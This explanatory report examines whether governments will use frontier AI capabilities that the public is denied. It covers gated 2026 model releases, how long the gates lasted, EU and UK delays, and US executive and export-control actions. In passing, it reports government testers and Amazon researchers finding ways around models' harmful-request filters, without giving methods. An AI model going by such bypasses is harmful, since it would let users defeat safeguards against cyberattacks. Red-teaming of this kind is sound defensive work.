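# Will Governments Use AI Capabilities That the Public Is Denied? Game Development, Large Software Projects and Scientific Discovery

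## What would count as withholding an AI capability from the public?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them over the internet. For several years, anyone with a credit card could use a model close to the best in existence. Some AI researchers expect AI companies and governments to start keeping the most capable systems for themselves and leave the public with weaker ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 of them expected this of systems with advanced coding or research abilities.

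Whether the forecast is coming true depends a good deal on what counts as withholding. A company can refuse to release a model while a rival sells the same capabilities to anyone. A government can have a model for a month and use it only to look for dangers. The question is easier to settle for particular capabilities than for AI as a whole, and three valuable ones are making complex games, carrying out large software projects and making scientific discoveries. Agents do much of this work. They are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Games can also be made with world models, which generate an environment that a player can move through and act in.

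### Models, capabilities and safeguarded versions

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a question or a pile of code, and produces an output. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A model has many capabilities, and models from several companies can have the same capability.

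"The company has not released its best model" is a claim about a model, whereas "nobody outside the government can have AI rewrite three million lines of old code" is about a capability. Only claims about capabilities settle the forecast. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) make a related distinction between how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability, and they complain that most debate about releasing models confuses the two.

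The public seldom buys the bare model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface or content filters. Developers can therefore sell a safeguarded version, meaning a publicly released model whose answers in dangerous fields they have blocked or weakened. According to *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while a private group got Claude Mythos 5. The two models may well be the same product for a game studio, but not for a virologist.

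A capability can be public even if the strongest model stays private. A competitor may sell a model that does the task equally well. Or the developer may keep its large model private and sell smaller ones made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected this. How much of the capability the public gets then depends on how much the smaller models retain. Developers could also keep frontier models in-house and sell products that run on them to customers in business, science and mathematics, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that some people see as a solution. And many tasks do not need the best model. Once a public model can finish a given kind of game, a stronger private one may only do it faster or with more polish.

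The public can gain a discovery without gaining the capability that produced it. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Everyone can read the proof, but mathematicians elsewhere cannot use the same model on their own problems. If any customer can submit a problem and pay for an answer, however, the public has the capability, even though customers never use the model directly.

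### The levels of access

A developer's staff nearly always get to use a model before anyone else. This use is called internal deployment, but writers define the term differently. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) applies it to models that a company chooses to use only internally, whether temporarily or permanently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes models that outsiders can use too, because a company may also use a model it sells to the public for sensitive internal work. The wider definition is safer for judging the forecast because it keeps readers from assuming that an internally deployed model is withheld from the public.

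Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues describe how the testers found ways around these filters. The forecast is about government users rather than testers. These users are the agencies that want a model to write their software, break into an adversary's network or design a new material.

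A gated release goes only to vetted partners, the companies and laboratories that a developer or a government has picked. A trusted-access programme is a standing scheme that gives vetted users a model, or functions of it, that others cannot use. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. By July the administration was dictating which companies got new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme through which companies get the most advanced models before the public does.

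The next level after partners is general release, when any member of the public or any business can use a model or buy access to it. The widest level is open-weight release, when anyone can download and run a model's trained parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but Toh and Jain explain that it loses these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. A general release can therefore be reversed. Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that O'Brien describes. Nobody could have withdrawn the models from private computers if people had already downloaded them.

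This order is typical but not fixed. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes a possible future in which a new model goes first to US national security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that have passed strict customer checks, and reaches everyone else a few months after its development. An agency with slow purchasing rules might instead start using a model after the public does.

### How a gap arises

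The most obvious way to withhold a capability is not to release the model that has it. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and people inside both companies have debated whether to release future frontier models at all.

Delay is more common. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, which Pistillo gives as an example of internal use that turned out to be temporary. The measure of delay is the lag, the time between one group's first use of a level of capability and another group's. The same lag is a bigger disadvantage when models improve faster, so being six months behind may matter more in 2026 than it did in 2023.

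Safeguards can create a gap between government and public access as soon as a capability is generally released. They restrict the public most when a capability has dual use, meaning it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A filter that stops someone from designing a virus may also stop someone else from designing a vaccine against it. Of the three capabilities, scientific discovery is the most exposed, since biology and chemistry have many such cases, and game-making is probably the least exposed.

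Price and usage limits also restrict access. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce computing power, and Leicht argues that this makes access to frontier models zero-sum. On this account, the problem remains even as prices fall, because last year's capabilities become cheap while the newest have been getting more expensive. A model can also solve harder problems when it uses more computing power to work on them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as inference-time scaling. An agency that can run thousands of copies of a model for a week therefore has quite different capabilities from a customer who reaches a usage cap on the same model after an hour.

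The least visible gap comes from better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user can get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than as released. The same reasoning applies to a government with its own engineers and secret data. But this gap need not favour governments, because many outside programmers work on getting more out of a model once it is on general release, and some may well do better than a government.

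### Four tests for the forecast

The forecast comes true for a capability if all of the following hold:

1. The capability exists: some AI model can do the task to a standard that people would pay for.
2. A government uses it for real work, and not only for testing.
3. No member of the public can buy comparable performance.
4. This lasts.

A capability must exist before anyone can withhold it, which rules out a fair amount of speculation. If no AI can yet make a large, polished game from start to finish, nobody is keeping that ability from the public.

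Requiring government use makes the tests stricter than what the researchers predicted in 2025. Field and colleagues note that by "internal" the researchers generally meant that companies would withhold a system from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies. If a company kept a model entirely to itself, that would partly confirm their prediction, and the public would have reason to object, but it would not be a case of a government using a capability the public is denied.

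This is also the hardest requirement to check. Agencies can hide what they do with a model, so public evidence can show that a government uses a capability but can rarely show that no government does. It is also not always clear where testing ends and use begins. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency with a private stock of software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could exploit them before anyone fixes them. An agency that used a safety review for this purpose would be using the model in its intelligence work, even if the review was officially a test.

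"Comparable performance" has to mean performance on the specific task, at similar quality and at a price and speed that a business in that line of work could accept. Any model from any seller can provide it. A version with safeguards counts if they don't block the task, but a release limited to selected partners does not, however many there are, because other customers still cannot buy it. Standard tests can show roughly how far one model trails another, as can the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. But two models with equal scores on these general measures may differ a lot at designing a game or a drug.

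The gap begins when a government first uses the capability for real work while the public cannot buy it, and ends when the public can. A gap of less than one month is brief, a gap of one to twelve months is moderate, and a gap of twelve months or more is lasting. Only a lasting gap makes the forecast true. The twelve-month threshold is a convention and one could argue for another, but with a much lower one, ordinary testing before a release could make the forecast true. Such testing can take half a year, as it did with GPT-4. A moderate gap can still do real harm to people without access, especially when progress is fast.

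### An invented example

Suppose a company, Larkfield, finishes a model named Kestrel in January. Its engineers find that Kestrel can rewrite an old computer system of several million lines of code in a modern language and test the result with hardly any help. Larkfield decides never to sell the model. On 1 March a national tax agency gets access under a private contract and uses Kestrel to replace its thirty-year-old payment system in five weeks for $2 million. A contractor had quoted two years and $60 million.

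The new payment system runs, so the capability exists. A government has used it for real work, because the agency put the software into service rather than testing Kestrel for dangers. In March and April no bank or hospital can buy anything similar, so the public lacks comparable performance. At this stage the case looks like a clear success for the forecast, and a newspaper that learned of the contract would probably report it as one.

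On 10 July a rival company releases its own model to the public. The model is weaker than Kestrel on most benchmarks, but a bank uses it to rewrite a system of the same size in seven weeks for $3 million, and the result works equally well. The public can now buy comparable performance, so the gap has closed after a little over four months. The weeks before March do not count towards the gap because only Larkfield could use Kestrel then. A gap of this length is moderate, so the forecast fails for this capability, even though Kestrel itself remains as secret as it was in January.

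Any of three changes to the story would reverse the verdict. If the rival's model had arrived in April of the following year, the gap would have lasted thirteen months and the forecast would have come true. It would also have come true if the model had been released in July at $200 million per project and stayed at that price until the next spring, since hardly any business would pay that to replace a system that a contractor could rebuild for $60 million. And if the rival's safeguards had blocked work on payment systems to prevent fraud, banks would have gone without the capability, even though game studios, for example, could have used it freely on their own old code.

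## Which AI models have been held back, and for how long?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave selected users access to new frontier models before selling them to everyone. Most of these delays lasted about two weeks, and the longest lasted nine weeks. Some functions, mostly in cybersecurity and biology, stay restricted after a model goes on sale, and the oldest of these restrictions has lasted eight months so far.

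Developers have held back AI models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the largest one to produce fake news and spam. It then released bigger versions in steps, ending with the largest on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. The public already had the capability by then, because two computer scientists had put their own copy online in August.

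GPT-4 was a different case because OpenAI did not tell the public that the model existed. The company finished training it in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it, partly with outside experts, before releasing it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft then disclosed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for about five weeks, so some members of the public had already used the model without knowing it.

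### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside partner did. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the risks of letting companies' internal models get far ahead of public ones. On 7 April Anthropic opened the model to outsiders through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly forty more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

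Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and it invited about 150 more organisations to join.

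The partners had access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. A bank could use it to search its payment system for vulnerabilities, but writing a new payment system fell outside that purpose. So the restrictions probably left even the partners little better off than the public at making games or carrying out large software projects. Only Anthropic could use the model for any purpose.

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. The public got its capabilities on 9 June through Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. That was 63 days after Project Glasswing began and 105 days after the first internal use.

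### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, reported that Claude subscribers could try it until 22 June without spending usage credits. On 12 June, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

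On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the restricted version, to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, O'Brien reported. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it worldwide, nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. For the first two weeks no customer had either model, so the shutdown was closer to a product recall than to a gate. The last five days fit the kind of gate the forecast describes, because a few organisations had Mythos 5 with the government's permission while everyone else had to wait.

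On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to roughly twenty customers. Two White House offices had requested the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

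Accounts differ a little on who chose the customers. O'Brien wrote that the administration had to approve them. According to the Reuters story in teiss, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI vetted its partners and shared their details with the authorities. In the same story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of "the government picking the customers", so officials probably had real influence over the choice.

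Altman had told employees that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. It came on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. The models had been held back for thirteen days. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported the next day that they were generally available in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets other companies' software call a model.

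### Google's Fairwind Program and the autumn releases

On 2 September, Google set up the Fairwind Program, a standing trusted-access programme. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, described it as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber defence tools. According to GadgetBond's *What is Google's Fairwind Program?* (2026), it started with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, and CodeMender, which finds and repairs flaws in code. Google soon used the programme for the early release of its general models too.

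The first of these was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to Fairwind members on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google said that capabilities at this level required a phased release and that it was still adjusting the model's safeguards with early testers' help (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access before release. On 13 October, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Ordinary subscribers got it that day through the Gemini app and Google Search (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*).

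Google had clearly been using Argon for some time by the time of the announcement. According to Zorz, Argon agents had already freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres and replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder. Other agents were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core in a safer programming language, although that code still had to pass audits and tests. Google's staff could start these large software projects before any customer could, but how long before is unknown.

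Gemini 4 Carbon followed the same course four weeks later. On 28 October, Google announced it for some cyber defenders, planned to widen access through Fairwind, and promised it to everyone else "as soon as possible" without giving a date (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported that only vetted defenders could use it. The general release came on 10 November, the date of *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

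Google charged no more for Carbon, its most capable model, than for Argon. Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Nearly any business could afford to try it at that price.

Two other autumn releases were barely restricted. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). On Microsoft's cloud service, it started in a limited-access programme (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). But a day later OpenAI was extending Astra to its Business customers and to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Anyone could buy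 such a subscription, so 4 September counts as the general release, even if many people would find the price steep.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, the same day it announced the model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company's own engineers had access earlier. During testing before the release, the new models helped them complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

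### Functions that stay gated

Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2 but different safeguards. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Anyone can buy Fable, so Anthropic is withholding a set of functions rather than the underlying model. Even a game studio might notice the difference if it asked Fable to test the studio's multiplayer servers by attacking them.

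OpenAI and Google also reserve some functions for vetted users. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, whose data end in May 2026, lists GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, a biology model from OpenAI, as trusted-access releases. According to Zorz, Google planned a version of Argon without cyber safeguards for its trusted defenders and its own teams. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google has since offered Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a special model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. Carbon's general release did not end this scheme, because the cyber model is a separate product.

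These restrictions have no end date. By 5 December, the public had been waiting 242 days, since 7 April, for a Mythos model without the cyber and biology blocks. If nothing changes, the wait will reach twelve months, the threshold for a lasting gap, on 7 April 2027. That alone would not make the forecast true, even for cybersecurity, because a rival's public model might do the same tasks. When the government shut down Fable 5 over its cyber abilities, Anthropic replied, according to the Atlantic Council, that other models on the market could already do what had alarmed officials.

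Access to Mythos has narrowed at times as well as widened. About fifty organisations had it in April, and in early June the plan was to extend it to two hundred. Access then fell to none before opening to a small group on 26 June. In July the Commerce Department confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. By November Anthropic was taking applications again and had recently expanded both verification programmes. As more applicants are accepted, hospitals and security firms may in practice have something close to a general release, but anyone who fails the check or has no organisation behind them will still be denied access.

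### How long a gate lasts

The table sets out the whole record. "Unknown" means that the company has published no date.

| Model | First internal use | Gate began | General release | Length | Who had it in between | Who imposed the gate, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Unknown | 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 days | OpenAI and a few research partners | OpenAI; fake news and spam |
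| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | No announced gate | 14 Mar 2023 | About 6 months, mostly internal | OpenAI, outside testers, Bing users near the end | OpenAI; safety testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 days | About 50 organisations, with 150 more invited in June | Anthropic; cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 12 June 2026, after 3 days on sale | 1 July 2026 | 19 days | No customers; a few had Mythos 5 from 26 June | Commerce Department; a way around its cyber safeguards |
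| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | About 20 customers | OpenAI, at the White House's request; cyber abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | 3 Sept 2026 | 4 Sept 2026 | 1 day | First customers in a phased rollout | OpenAI; reason unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Before 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 days | Cyber defenders in Fairwind | Google; safeguards still under adjustment |
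| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | 28 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 13 days | Cyber defenders in Fairwind | Google; defenders first |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Before 9 Nov 2026 | None | 9 Nov 2026 | 0 days | Nobody outside testing | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | None so far | Still gated | Vetted organisations | Anthropic and, from June, the Commerce Department; cyber and biology misuse |

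Five restrictions on access to whole models began and ended in 2026: those on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Argon and Carbon. Their median length was thirteen days, and Mythos Preview raised the mean to about twenty-one. Including the Fable 5 shutdown and the immediate release of Fable 5.2 does not change the median. On the scale of brief, moderate and lasting gaps, only Mythos Preview's reached moderate.

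Five cases from three companies in seven months are a very small sample. They also aren't fully independent, because two of the three thirteen-day gates were Google's and went through the same programme. The median is a fair guide to what companies did in the summer and autumn of 2026, but a much weaker guide to what they would do with a model that worried them more.

The reasons in the table may matter more than the averages. When a company or government gave a reason for restricting a model in 2026, it was nearly always the risk of cyberattacks, with biology a distant second. Nobody held a model back because it was too good at making games or writing ordinary software. The public had to wait for those capabilities because they came in the same model as the dangerous ones, and got them once the developer was satisfied with its filters or the government was satisfied with the developer. This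 would explain why Anthropic needed 63 days for the first Mythos model and none for Fable 5.2, since it had by then built and tested safeguards for the earlier versions. But competition could explain the shorter waits just as well.

These delays are all counted from the day the first outside customers got a model. They are longer if counted from the start of internal use, which for Mythos was 105 days before Fable 5 launched and 127 days before Fable 5 came back. That starting date isn't known for any other 2026 model, so a typical internal head start can't be calculated. Governments may also get a head start. The June executive order provides for companies to offer their models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to the Reuters story in teiss. The full 30 days plus a typical gate would put officials about six weeks ahead of the public, although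 the early access is meant for testing.

*Beware delaying public deployment* treats the date a company starts using a model internally as more important than the date of public release. It warns that a company will use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, and that model to build the next, while outsiders see only products that are months out of date. On this view, delaying the public release does little good unless the company also slows its own use, and Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The essay accepts that a delay gives defenders time to prepare for attacks, at least in the short term. The 10,000 flaws found by Project Glasswing's partners are decent evidence of this, and they seem worth a nine-week delay.

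A more serious problem is that the record includes only models that somebody has announced, so the table omits the far stronger unreleased models that Mills's sources describe. Short periods of restricted access for announced models don't rule out long ones for models that few people outside the companies know about.

### Delays in Europe

A model can also be available in one country but not in another. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, checked whether 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the US. The companies released 11% of them late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

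GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. Of 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, it attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and the question of whether companies may train on personal data. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by the data. GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator.

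Delays rarely affected the best models. Britons never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. People in the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked highest and its web app was not available to them. Even then, European developers could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans, so a company with a programmer or two still had access.

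None of the 68 cases would count towards the forecast, because members of the public in the US could buy the models even when Europeans could not. The study also starts from the US release, so it cannot include a model that a company withheld from everyone. Its 11% figure measures how evenly companies release their products across countries, and the share of models withheld from the whole public could be higher or lower.

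The pattern changed in 2026. In the first five months of the year, GovAI found no case of a publicly released model arriving late in the EU or the UK, but it found several models that only selected organisations could use. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than their own regulators are. The events of June and July fit this view. The order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals, and when Mythos 5 returned, a hospital in Berlin could not apply for it because the Commerce Department had reserved it for approved organisations in the United States.

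## Why do governments restrict AI models, and by what powers?

The US government restricted new AI models in 2026 mainly because they were good at finding ways to break into computer systems. It has few clear legal powers to impose such restrictions. Apart from one order against Anthropic, it has relied on companies agreeing to its requests, which they have had strong reasons to do. The restrictions have little to do with games or ordinary software, but restricting a whole model takes away its capabilities in those areas too.

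### Reasons to hold a model back

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. Banks, utilities and hospitals can use it to find and patch holes in their systems, while attackers can use it to freeze payments or shut down hospitals, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains. If defenders get the model a few weeks early, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers start looking. That work takes people, though, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

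Governments also want to deny capabilities to foreign rivals, who don't need to steal a model if they can subscribe to it. A Just Security essay on export rules gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. Foreign companies can also distil any model they can use. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models.

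An intelligence agency may want early access to a model for its own operations, and the executive order of June 2026 doesn't rule that out. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government should see early. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The order mentions limits on how agencies may use a model during the early access period, but it doesn't set any.

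Control over access also gives a government leverage over companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling points that others must pass through, which lets it reward allies and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

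Anthropic's case offers some evidence of this motive. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated. His celebration doesn't prove that he caused the action, and allies of the administration denied any connection.

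Some of these reasons would last longer than others. Defenders need a head start only until they have patched the flaws that a model can find. The reasons to deny a model to foreign rivals or to use it as leverage have no such end point. If a restriction lasts more than a year, denial and leverage are therefore the likelier causes, and both could apply to a capability that is valuable but not dangerous.

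### What a restriction costs

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. The Fable 5 shutdown gave foreign customers a good reason to consider alternatives, because it came without warning and cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

The Japanese laboratory Sakana responded by advertising a model with frontier capability and no risk of export controls, according to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, thought the episode had angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. It is unclear how many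 customers switched. Nineteen days is a short time to replace a supplier, but the episode may well influence a bank choosing one for the next five years.

Restrictions can also fail to contain AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, not uranium, because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends putting effort into defence rather than restriction.

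Similar worries shaped the June order before Trump signed it. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and Trump shelved it, fearing it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Known also as Executive Order 14409, it gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review of new models with the following steps:

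1. The agencies develop secret tests of how good models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models pass it and so become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
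4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The framework is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It sets no limits on internal deployment.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security concludes that a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely, and nothing in the text rules that out. So far, partners have had models to themselves for only a couple of weeks in most cases, but the companies and officials chose those periods and could choose longer ones.

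It is also unclear what happens if the government hasn't finished its tests after 30 days, or if it disagrees with a developer about how to fix a problem. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could go ahead, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation.

The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing games or drugs but very poor at hacking. Such a model is hard to imagine at the frontier, however, because models that are good at writing software tend to be good at finding flaws in it. The order may therefore cover most of the best models for large software projects.

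The order widens access in one respect by instructing CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council.

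The two sides disagree about what led to this. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on the technical point. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

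The department lifted the order after Anthropic accepted conditions. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The promise to coordinate may matter more than the shutdown, because it lets officials influence Anthropic's later releases without a published rule.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials acted bluntly in this episode because they lacked intermediate remedies. An official who wanted Anthropic to repair one filter had no established way to require only that repair.

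### Can using a model be an export?

The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which control sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The notice takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

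Technology can legally be exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Russian colleague in the same office, the law treats this "release" as an export to Russia, known as a deemed export. The department apparently reasons that a foreign national who uses Fable 5 receives a release of it.

The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a considerable stretch. A user gets an answer to a prompt but never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department can reply that users can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct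 source code from them.

A more basic problem was that the order did not match the section cited in the letter. That section concerns military intelligence work by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Danes, and named no military use.

A narrower theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves exports, looks stronger. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that explains how to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would cover only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed the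 Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign use of American technology over the internet under export law, an act Congress would have little need for if existing law already covered such use.

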